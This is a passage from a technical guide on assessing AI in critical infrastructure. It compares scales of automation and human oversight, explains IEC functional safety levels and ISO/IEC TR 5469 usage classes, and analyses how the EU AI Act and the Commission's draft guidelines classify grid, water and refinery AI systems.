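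Even the term "in the loop" has no fixed meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* uses it to mean that a person influences most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it operates, which is looser than approving each one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, has a separate level below "in the loop" called "human control". This level is for AI that cannot initiate further actions without a user's confirmation, which most people would call "human in the loop".

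### One assistant on every scale

The next table rates two versions of the grid assistant. The first waits for approval before running its plan. In the second, the utility has changed one setting so that the plan runs after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels it. The wording of the NRC and ABB scales is easy enough to apply to grids, although neither scale was written for them.

| Scale | Waits for approval | Acts after 60 seconds | What decides the rating |
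|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 of 10 | Level 6 of 10 | Whether the action waits for the person |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Choosing an action: medium; the rest: high | Choosing an action: high; the rest: high | How much of each function is automatic |
| ISO/IEC, grades of automation | Partial | Conditional, if someone is ready to take over | What the system performs by itself, and who stands by |
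| ISO/IEC, "autonomous" | No | No | Whether the system can change its own goal or domain |
| EU AI Act | Some autonomy, no grade | Some autonomy, no grade | Whether it has any independence from people |
| NRC | Level 2, arguably 3 | Level 3 | Who makes the decision, and what it could affect |
| ABB | Level 3 | Level 3 | Whether people confirm actions or act as the fallback |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Whether approval is mandatory |
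| *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | Human control | A higher level | Whether the AI can start an action without confirmation |

The change of setting turns advice into supervised automation, but it doesn't change how the system is classified under ABB's scale, the AI Act's definition or the ISO/IEC definition of "autonomous". The two definitions were written for other purposes, and they are useless as evidence that an operator is in charge.

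The NRC rating is uncertain because level 2 requires a person to both vet the recommendation and carry it out, and here the software carries it out after a person vets it. Level 2 still fits better, because the NRC describes it as a machine helping a human make decisions, and level 3 as a human supervising a machine that makes them. A company that wanted less scrutiny would also choose level 2, so the assessor should write down the reason for the choice.

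No scale in the table gives the minimum time a person needs to interrupt the system. If the utility cut the countdown from 60 seconds to two, the assistant would no longer have a human on the loop in any useful sense, since that mode requires a person who can interrupt. Sharma and Pursiainen's definitions don't specify where between 60 and two seconds this change happens. Their modes and Sheridan and Verplank's levels are the most useful scales for distinguishing advice from automation. To distinguish supervised automation from autonomous control, the assessor needs measured times from the plant.

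### The case against levels

Some researchers think that placing systems on a scale of automation does more harm than good. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, titled one section of its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The board had seen the armed services spend a great deal of time and money on competing definitions. The services were also using levels as milestones for developing unmanned vehicles, as if each level were technically harder to achieve than the one below.

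The board considered this a misreading of Sheridan, who wanted terms to describe how people and computers are interacting at any given time during a mission. A mission consists of many functions that change as it proceeds, often several at once, and each can divide the work between people and computers differently. The board argued that developers who aim for a particular level of automation neglect the displays and tools that people need to work with the machine. The resulting designs are brittle and need extra staff.

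On a calm day, the grid assistant waits for approval. During a thunderstorm, the utility might let it reconnect lines automatically after lightning strikes, while an operator still approves any change that relieves an overload. No single level correctly describes the assistant during the storm. An assessor who visited in calm weather and wrote "level 5" would have missed the hours when the assistant does the most on its own.

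*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) takes up the board's findings and adds other objections, including that the levels aren't consistently ordered, because it isn't always clear whether one action is "higher" than another. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were capable of more than they were allowed to do, because engineers feared costly failures and directed them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

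Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly describe how much freedom a machine has, and they don't rank machines by capability or danger. A crude timer that opens a valve every night and reports it afterwards is at level 7, two levels above the far more sophisticated grid assistant. The danger depends on how the machine's freedom compares with its competence in that particular plant, and the level doesn't measure competence.

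Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage people to think of work as a sequence of separate duties, when people and machines often work on the same task together. Suppose the operator keeps one of the two proposed breaker movements and replaces the other. The assistant recalculates, warns that a transformer will now run hot, and suggests a third breaker, which the operator accepts. It would be hard to say who chose the final plan, and calling it "level 5" leaves out the most reassuring fact about it, that the operator understood the proposal well enough to change it.

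Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with the researcher Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real life. If so, an assessor can't infer from a "level 5" rating that operators scrutinise what they approve.

Some of these objections matter more here than others. The Defense Science Board mainly objected to using levels as a plan for developing vehicles. By its own account, Sheridan meant them as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given time, which is close to what an assessor needs. The Board also said that humans supervise all systems to some degree, which is true in the sense that somebody designed them and set their limits. But that kind of supervision didn't let anyone intervene in Ohio in 2003 before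 the relay on the Sammis-Star line acted. The objection that a product doesn't have one fixed level is stronger, and the only good answer to it is to stop giving products a single level.

### Levels that a regulator can check

The main argument for keeping levels is that regulators need to write rules with categories an inspector can check. An inspector would struggle to find a company in breach of a rule requiring "good teamwork between people and machines", even though that may be the better goal. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* reports that the standards body SAE made a similar point about its levels for cars, which lawmakers cite because laws need precise language. Those levels also avoid part of the problem with changing modes, because ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) applies them to whichever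 feature is engaged at the time.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the car levels to corporate information systems and gives each level a verifiable criterion. At its level 2, for example, the system may recommend actions only from an explicit, bounded catalogue, a human decides whether to execute them, and the system logs every recommendation. At level 3, it may execute actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, but it has to escalate anything outside its domain, and the company needs enough staff to handle those escalations. An inspector could ask for the catalogue, the log and the staffing figures. Most of the criteria would also apply to physical plants, although they were not written for them.

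*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), on systems that combine people, computers and physical equipment, defines each level by the actions available to the automation. This definition suits an assessor, who can apply it using the list of actions found by tracing the path to the equipment. If the declared set of actions for calm weather is "propose switching plans" but the assistant's account also has permission to reconnect lines, the declaration is wrong, whatever level the company has claimed.

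A drawback of checkable categories is that they describe a system's design rather than how people use it. In an example from the ISO road-vehicle standard, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, an operator who approves every plan without reading it still has the role of approver, so the assistant stays at level 5. An inspector can verify the role from documents and permissions, but needs evidence about behaviour to find out whether anyone performs it.

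The critics and the regulators can both get most of what they want if the assessor rates each function separately in each mode. For the grid assistant, with Sheridan and Verplank's levels, the record might look like this:

| Function | Calm weather | Storm mode |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve an overloaded line | 5 | 5 |
| Reconnect a line after lightning | 5 | 7 |
| Disconnect customers to save the grid | 4 | 4 |

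The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* would add a written explanation of what each level means in practice and why it is appropriate. The record should also name whoever can turn on storm mode. If the assistant can, requiring the operator's approval in calm weather offers little protection, and the assessor should judge the assistant by the storm column.

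## Checking for a safety function under the IEC standards

A record of what each function does by itself doesn't show how much harm would follow if it failed. The grid assistant could reconnect a line without approval but could only suggest disconnecting customers, even though disconnecting customers may be what prevents a blackout. Before anyone proposed giving such functions to AI, engineers had a method for finding them and deciding how reliable they must be. The method comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment.

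### Ordinary control and safety functions

The general standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in 1998. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) calls IEC 61508 the manufacturers' standard because equipment makers certify their products under it. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine and run those products. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of the main part of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment.

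Both standards start from the "equipment under control", the machinery or plant that could hurt someone. An ordinary control system makes this equipment do its job. Safety functions are added to this, each meant to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in one specific hazardous event.

Lundteigen's example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid, with a control loop that keeps the liquid at the right level. If an outlet valve closes by mistake, pressure builds up and the vessel could explode. One safety function closes the inlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical relief valve releases gas if the pressure keeps rising. Engineers estimate the risk as if neither safeguard existed. They compare that risk with what the company or the authorities will tolerate, and add safety functions until the remaining risk is low enough.

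The company must record the result in a safety requirements specification, which lists every safety function and how reliable it must be, and must keep this document up to date. An assessor should obtain it before studying the AI. The AI performs at least part of a safety function if it carries out any step of a function on the list, such as interpreting the sensor reading that triggers a shutdown.

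The specification can omit a safety function, though. In many machines, and in railway signalling, safety depends on control that runs continuously during normal operation. Lundteigen points out that the functional safety standards also cover such control. Suppose an AI model regulates the cooling of a chemical reactor that has no separate shutdown and would overheat within minutes without cooling. The model then performs a safety function, even if the company classified it as process control.

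### Safety integrity levels

The standards grade each safety function from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The grade applies to one function, such as "close the inlet on high pressure", rather than to the whole safety system. Lundteigen gives these limits:

| Level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
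| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The middle column is for functions that the plant needs less than once a year on average, like most emergency shutdowns. The right column is for functions that it needs more often or all the time. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and don't use it, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

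For functions in the middle column, the number of hazardous events follows from a short formula:

$$\text{hazardous events per year} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

The demand rate is the number of times per year the safety function is needed. If the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year and the shutdown fails once in 200 demands, the vessel gets dangerously over-pressurised about once every 200 years.

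In one of Lundteigen's calculations, the valve closes once a year and the risk has to fall by a factor of 1,000. The shutdown provides a factor of 100 and the relief valve a factor of 10. A factor of 100 means a failure probability of 0.01, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the engineers choose SIL 2, the stricter level.

A SIL also determines how strictly engineers have to design, program, test and document the function. The standards include these requirements because the failure probability leaves out some kinds of failure, especially design mistakes. AI vendors usually report accuracy, but recognising 99.9% of dangerous conditions in a test isn't enough for a model to reach SIL 2. The test data probably resembles the training data, whereas real demands on a safety function often arise in rare and strange situations. The figure also doesn't show how the developers specified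 the model or who checked their work.

Multiplying the two factors in the vessel example is valid only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. The ordinary control system must also be independent of the safeguards, so engineers keep it separate from the shutdown system.

Ordinary control can still earn some credit for reducing risk. Many companies divide up the risk reduction with a method called layers of protection analysis, in which the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the failure probability of each safeguard. For the ordinary control system, that probability can't be lower than 0.1, so the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction. It can claim none if the control system caused the fault. Lundteigen's reason for the limit is that nobody can argue that ordinary control is more reliable than the weakest SIL 1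 function. (Analysts may also give credit for an operator's response to an alarm, which depends on how much time the operator has.)

The limit applies to an AI in the ordinary control system, however well it performs. Even if a refinery has years of data in which its AI model prevented 49 out of 50 pressure problems, it can't claim a risk reduction factor of 50 in the analysis. To claim that factor, it would have to build the AI as a safety function and meet the requirements for one.

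### An AI that raises risk from outside the safety system

An AI can make a plant more dangerous without performing a safety function. Suppose a refinery connects an AI optimiser to the ordinary controls of a pressure vessel. The optimiser has no access to the emergency shutdown, which fails once in 200 demands. Previously, the pressure reached the shutdown limit about once in ten years. The optimiser discovers that the vessel uses less energy near the limit and keeps it there, so that small disturbances now trigger a shutdown about once in two years. The demand rate has gone from 0.1 to 0.5 a year:

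$$0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0005 \text{ hazardous events per year}$$

$$0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025 \text{ hazardous events per year}$$

The expected frequency of this event at the refinery has risen fivefold, from once in 2,000 years to once in 400, even though the shutdown is just as reliable as before.

The SIL can hide this. If the company tolerates one such event in 1,000 years, the shutdown was good enough before the optimiser was added but no longer is. To meet the target again, it would have to fail no more than once in 500 demands, instead of once in 200. Both rates are within SIL 2, so the label doesn't show that the requirement is now two and a half times stricter.

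The problem can take years to show up in shutdown records. If shutdowns occur at random, a vessel that averages one every two years still has a 37% chance of going two years without any. An assessor can learn more, and sooner, from how close to the limit the optimiser keeps the pressure. If demands on the shutdown rise to one a year or more, it moves to the right-hand column of the SIL table, and the engineers have to redo the calculation with a different measure.

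All of this assumes that the shutdown still works when the optimiser goes wrong. If both use the same pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor can matter far more than the demand rate. Suppose the sensor gets stuck at a low reading once in 50 years. The optimiser then raises the pressure, and the shutdown doesn't react because it gets the same low reading. If every such fault ends in over-pressure, it adds 0.02 hazardous events a year, eight times the 0.0025 calculated above.

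An optimiser could also reduce the demand rate, for instance by correcting disturbances earlier than a conventional controller would. But if the company responds to fewer shutdowns by testing the shutdown valve less often, the vessel's safety starts to depend on the optimiser, which nobody designed for that purpose.

### What the 2010 edition does with AI

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part, IEC 61508-3, lists techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

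"Not recommended" is formally weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. The entry is also narrower than either summary suggests. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an unchanged copy of it. Both list the entry as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", among techniques for software architecture. Taken literally, it covers AI that corrects faults, not a trained model that decides when to shut down a reactor.

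In practice Lundteigen's stricter reading is safer, because a trained model also has trouble with the general properties that IEC 61508-3 requires of safety software. The standard requires a correct specification, but a trained model's specification is mostly implicit in its training data. Reviewers can't check the model for design faults the way they check ordinary code. The software must also be simple enough for engineers to verify fully, and it must behave predictably every time the plant needs the function.

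Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays in safety systems. Many thought software was hard to inspect, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. The industry responded by agreeing on ways to write and check safety software, which led to IEC 61508. AI may follow the same route, but the precedent is only moderately encouraging, because programmers in the 1990s could compare their code with a specification and nobody can write a complete one for many trained models.

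### The usage levels and technology classes of TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), as the technical report is titled, offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI by usage level, which depends on the AI's relation to the safety function, and by technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to assure it. The examples in this table are hypothetical and concern a petrol tank with a safety function that prevents overflow:

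| Usage level | Where developers or companies use the AI | Automated decisions possible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system | Yes | A neural network watches camera images and closes the inlet before the tank overflows |
| A2 | In the safety system | No | A model looks for signs that the inlet valve is sticking and reports them |
| B1 | Only while developing the safety system | Yes | An AI tool writes the shut-off logic, which then acts by itself |
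| B2 | Only while developing the safety system | No | An AI tool suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Doesn't affect the level | An optimiser sets the filling rate and so changes how often the tank gets too full |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Doesn't affect the level | A model on a separate computer predicts next month's petrol sales |

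Level A1 is the clearest case because the AI can decide what the safety function does. The report's example for A2 is diagnostics, where the AI can't decide this but can still be critical to safety. If maintenance staff rely on the model to find sticking valves and it misses one, the tank may have no working shut-off until the next test. The report therefore allows the evaluation to vary with how much safety depends on the diagnosis.

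The wording of B1 and B2 is harder to apply. B1 covers AI that developers use only during development, where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible". This seems to mean that the finished function decides by itself, even though the AI that helped create it is no longer there. An assessor who searches the plant for AI would find none at either level, and could learn that AI was used only by asking the developers how they wrote the logic. This matters more now that AI tools write a great deal of software.

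Level C includes the refinery optimiser. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The level also covers AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure wouldn't make the remaining risk unacceptable. An AI qualifies for level D only if the company separates it and controls its behaviour enough to rule out any effect on the safety function. An AI whose account can change the shutdown limit doesn't qualify, regardless of why the company bought it.

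Automated decisions therefore separate A1 from A2 and B1 from B2, and play no part in C or D.

The three technology classes are:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose coefficients they set by hand would usually qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
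- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

One product can contain components of several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely class II or III.

The report then combines the two scales. For class I, engineers can apply the existing standards at any level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III at those levels, no adequate method is known, according to the report. At level D, a company can use any class and let the model keep learning during operation. At every other level, learning has to stop before the system goes into service.

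These combinations give companies a strong reason to prefer level D. Under the report's scheme, a deep-learning optimiser that keeps learning and affects the demand rate has no acceptable route at level C. That restriction no longer applies if the company argues that the optimiser is sufficiently separate from the shutdown and classifies it as level D. An assessor should therefore examine this claim more closely than most others.

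Even specialists can disagree about whether a system performs a safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system to help operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, one model estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators get a map of predicted concentrations that also shows how certain the predictions are. A separate emergency shutdown acts automatically when the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn, about 4% in air.

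Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D because the shutdown is independent and would work even if the AI failed. This is a good argument that the shutdown is reliable, but level C seems the better classification because the forecast can affect how often the shutdown is needed. The forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. If it succeeds, it lowers the demand rate, which is the report's own example of level C. A reassuring but wrong forecast could also raise the demand rate by persuading an operator to wait. Under level C, the developers would lose an advantage they attribute to level D, online updating. In their design, the AI and the shutdown can also use the same sensor data, so their independence depends partly on the sensors.

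### The next edition and TS 22440

IEC is about to replace the 2010 edition. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on the general requirements in Part 1 and on the third edition of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

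IEC lists a clarification about AI, based on software technology classes, among the main changes to Part 1 in the new edition. In a draft from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause doesn't mention class III. If the final text keeps this clause, developers will have a way to use some AI in safety functions under the standard, subject to conditions. The software part also gains an annex with guidance on data-driven systems. It also has new requirements for developers' support tools, which could affect AI at levels B1 and B2.

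TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and, unlike it, will contain requirements. It has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, specifies that engineers should use that part with the applicable functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

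The series isn't finished. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. The third edition of IEC 61508 could come out before the document it needs for class II. Until both exist, a vendor who calls an AI safety function "compliant with IEC 61508" should be able to say which edition they mean, which class the AI belongs to, and what additional requirements the developers applied.

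### Reliability without authority

The IEC standards work well for determining what must be reliable. They identify the functions that protect people and set a failure probability for each. TR 5469 adds that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI, so a company can't ask for a lower SIL because its model is new or hard to test.

A system's level is separate from the question of who is in charge of the plant, which the standards mostly don't cover. One refinery might let its optimiser set the pressure all night with nobody watching, while at another an operator studies the optimiser's suggestions and enters the ones that make sense. Both optimisers are at level C because both affect the demand rate. A system at a different level can also act without human review, as the first optimiser does. A shutdown at level A1, like a protective relay, acts before anyone can stop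 it.

| What the AI does | Usage level | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the pressure at night with nobody watching | C | Autonomous control |
| Suggests a pressure, which an operator may enter | C | Advice |
| Closes the inlet at high pressure, too fast for anyone to intervene | A1 | Autonomous control |
| Tells maintenance staff that a valve may be sticking | A2 | Advice |

TR 5469 discusses human supervisors, who may approve an AI's decisions or intervene in critical situations. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a human in the loop sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can create new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully. A plant operator could make the same mistake by overriding an AI that has slowed the filling of a tank for a good reason.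 But the usage level doesn't record whether there is a supervisor, how much time they have or how good their judgement is.

The report also proposes giving supervisors an aid, such as a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each decision, and places this aid at level C or D. That rating makes sense for judging whether the aid can disable a safety function. It could mislead someone judging who makes the decisions, because an operator who always follows the simulation is letting it decide, even though the company may have rated it as having no effect on safety. The report offers no method for AI that supplies safety information to users, so its guidance may not cover a chatbot that tells an operator whether a relief valve is fit for service.

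An assessor therefore needs to record the usage level and the type of control separately for each function. Neither entry determines whether the function is a "safety component" under European Union law, which defines that term separately.

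## Applying European Union law

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Companies that make these systems have to manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An AI system that helps to run a power grid or a waterworks is high-risk if it is a *safety component*, and the definition of that term doesn't mention control. An AI that runs pumps on its own can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though one that only reports the water pressure can be subject to them.

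### Four steps to a classification

An assessor starts with the kind of infrastructure. Annex III of the Act lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list is closed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave out oil pipelines, refineries, hydrogen, and safety components in nuclear energy production. Ports aren't on the list either. AI in these places can still be high-risk under a separate route for products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and pressure equipment. The AI must be the product or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body.

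The next step is the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14), which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026. A component can qualify in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Suppose a water utility uses one model to stop a pump before the pressure bursts a main, and another to choose the pressure that uses the least electricity. The first model qualifies because its purpose is protective. The second is meant only to save energy, but it may also qualify because a failure could lower the pressure enough to let dirty groundwater into the pipes.

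The amendment then adds Article 6(1a), under which a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Because the list includes automation, taking over an operator's work doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The vendor of the energy-saving model would rely on this exclusion.

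Under Article 6(1b), an otherwise excluded system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". The energy-saving model therefore counts as one if a wrong setpoint would contaminate the water. If an independent device keeps the pressure above a safe minimum whatever the model chooses, the model probably remains excluded, because its failure would not endanger anyone. An assessor who has traced the system's path to the equipment and looked for independent safeguards already has most of the evidence for this step.

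Article 3(14) includes property, but Article 6(1b) leaves it out. A cooling optimiser whose failure could wreck a hall of servers without hurting anyone seems to fall within the definition, but the exclusion seems to remove it, and no provision clearly brings it back into scope. A court might decide otherwise after reading the provisions together.

A system's *provider*, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, defines its intended purpose. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude them if the advertising promotes them.

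This matters most for general-purpose language-model agents. If a utility gives such an agent a safety task that its provider never intended, the utility can legally become the provider, with a provider's duties. Under the European Union's July amendment, the original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers have good reason to specify this, and the utility would then have to demonstrate the safety of a model it knows little about.

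### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Companies that follow harmonised standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards for high-risk AI had come out, on quality management.

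Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a type and model rather than to each installation. A vendor that lawfully installs one copy of its grid software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some municipal waterworks, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

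The exemption could also cover a shift from advice to automation. Suppose that in 2027 a utility installs a switching assistant that waits for operators' approval, then in 2029 uses an existing setting to let it act by itself. The assistant's design arguably hasn't changed, even though the operators' role is completely different.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft in September. An assessor should check for a final version before relying on any example in them. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice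 of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The draft also came out seven weeks before the European Union signed the amendment on 8 July, and the draft's chapter on infrastructure doesn't mention Article 6(1b).

The European Commission's draft concludes that human supervision has no effect on whether a system falls within Annex III, because involving a person doesn't change what the system is for. The grid assistant from earlier sections, which proposes switching to relieve an overloaded line, would therefore have the same classification whether it waits for approval or acts after 60 seconds. This is a sensible rule because it stops vendors from making a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring someone to press "approve", but it also means that the classification can't be used to determine who is in charge.

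#### Who uses the system

The draft adds a condition that isn't in Annex III. A system is high-risk under the infrastructure heading only if its user is a *critical entity*, a company that a national government has identified as critical under the EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system falls outside the category when a company without that status uses it.

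The Commission relies on a cross-reference in the Act to the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. Governments identify critical entities among the companies that provide such services, and the Commission reads the reference to the infrastructure as also referring to these companies. This reading is possible but not obvious, since a pipe can be necessary for a town's drinking water even if no government has identified its owner as a critical entity.

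Two similar waterworks could thus use the same pressure-control model under different rules. The condition helps keep the rules away from small sites where a failure would affect few people, which fits the Act's focus on harm "at large scale". However, it also makes the classification depend on how thoroughly each government identifies its critical entities. In September 2025, Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported that most governments had yet to implement the directive, although they had until July 2026 to identify these entities.

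Vendors also face a problem, because they have to classify a system before selling it, but a customer's status as a critical entity may be confidential. The European Commission replies that vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for everyone, and that critical entities can demand compliance in their contracts without giving the reason. This should work for a large grid operator with a good legal department, but a smaller utility that forgets to ask may buy a product that its vendor never prepared for high-risk use.

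#### What the examples have in common

The Commission's main test is whether the AI "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure" against harm to people or damage to property. Purely supportive, informational or optimising systems are out. Its examples, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats, include these:

| What the AI does | High-risk? | The draft's explanation |
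|---|---|---|
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It limits possible harm to road users |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | It only provides insights |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Yes | It contributes to safe public transport |
| Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
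| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data as a basis for later improvements | No | It only enriches human decisions |
| Warns the grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |

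Under the draft, control of the equipment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be covered. The translation tool and the bridge monitor are covered although they control nothing. Software that optimises a data network is excluded, even though it may act continuously without human input. Control would explain only the two traffic examples, where the system that changes the lights is covered and the one that only does analysis is not.

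Some of the draft's reasons conflict. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect trouble and can't intervene, but it includes a water-pressure sensor, which has the same limitation. It treats the bridge monitor as a safety component partly because the bridge can operate without it, comparing it to an emergency button. Yet it treats traffic analysis as harmless partly because traffic systems can function without it. Being dispensable can't count both for and against a classification unless something else distinguishes the cases.

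The anomaly detectors are harder still to reconcile. One supports later improvements and another supports live decisions about a shutdown, so it makes sense to classify those two differently. But the outage warning also works live, and it informs the control centre, where an operator may switch loads in response. That is very close to supporting decisions about load and stability. The European Commission excludes the warning from the high-risk category because it "does not act on itself", but that reason would also exclude the high-risk detector, and it fits badly with the rule that human involvement is irrelevant.

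The Commission also reasons that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one. This addresses only false alarms, and not completely, because an operator could respond to one with unnecessary switching. A missed warning is more dangerous than a false alarm when operators have come to depend on the system.

The best way to reconcile most of the examples is to ask what else would prevent the harm if the AI failed silently. The draft says that an assessor should consider backup systems, which explains the pipeline example, where independent safety systems remain, and the bridge example, where a collapse might otherwise go undetected. By the same test, a grid anomaly detector would count as a safety component when operators rely on it to order a shutdown and nothing else would alert them, but not when ordinary alarms cover the same faults. The traffic light example fits less well, because signal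 controllers commonly have a separate safeguard against conflicting green lights. That ought to count against calling the AI a safety component, at least for collisions at the junction.

The Commission concedes that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could mislead companies that buy and sell power, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply. The draft still excludes the forecast because the link to harm isn't direct. The word "directly" appears in a recital to the 2024 Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, but not in Article 3(14) or Article 6(1b). The test in Article 6(1b) is whether a failure *would* endanger people.

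For an ordinary forecast the Commission's answer is probably right anyway, because dispatchers and reserve generators usually correct the error in time. That reason no longer holds if the forecast starts generators automatically and reserves are short. The draft treats several AI systems as one when their combined outputs materially influence a decision, and it extends this to AI agents that work together. This should stop a vendor from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules that each look low-risk. The passage concerns combinations of AI systems, so it is less clear whether it applies when a forecasting model feeds dispatch software that is not AI.

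The next table shows how the law and the draft apply to systems from earlier sections, assuming a critical entity uses each one.

| System | Type of control | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Grid assistant that waits for approval | Advice | High-risk, because relieving an overloaded line prevents damage |
| The same assistant, acting after 60 seconds | Supervised automation | High-risk, for the same reason |
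| AI that cools a data centre with operators watching | Supervised automation | Not high-risk unless its failure would endanger people |
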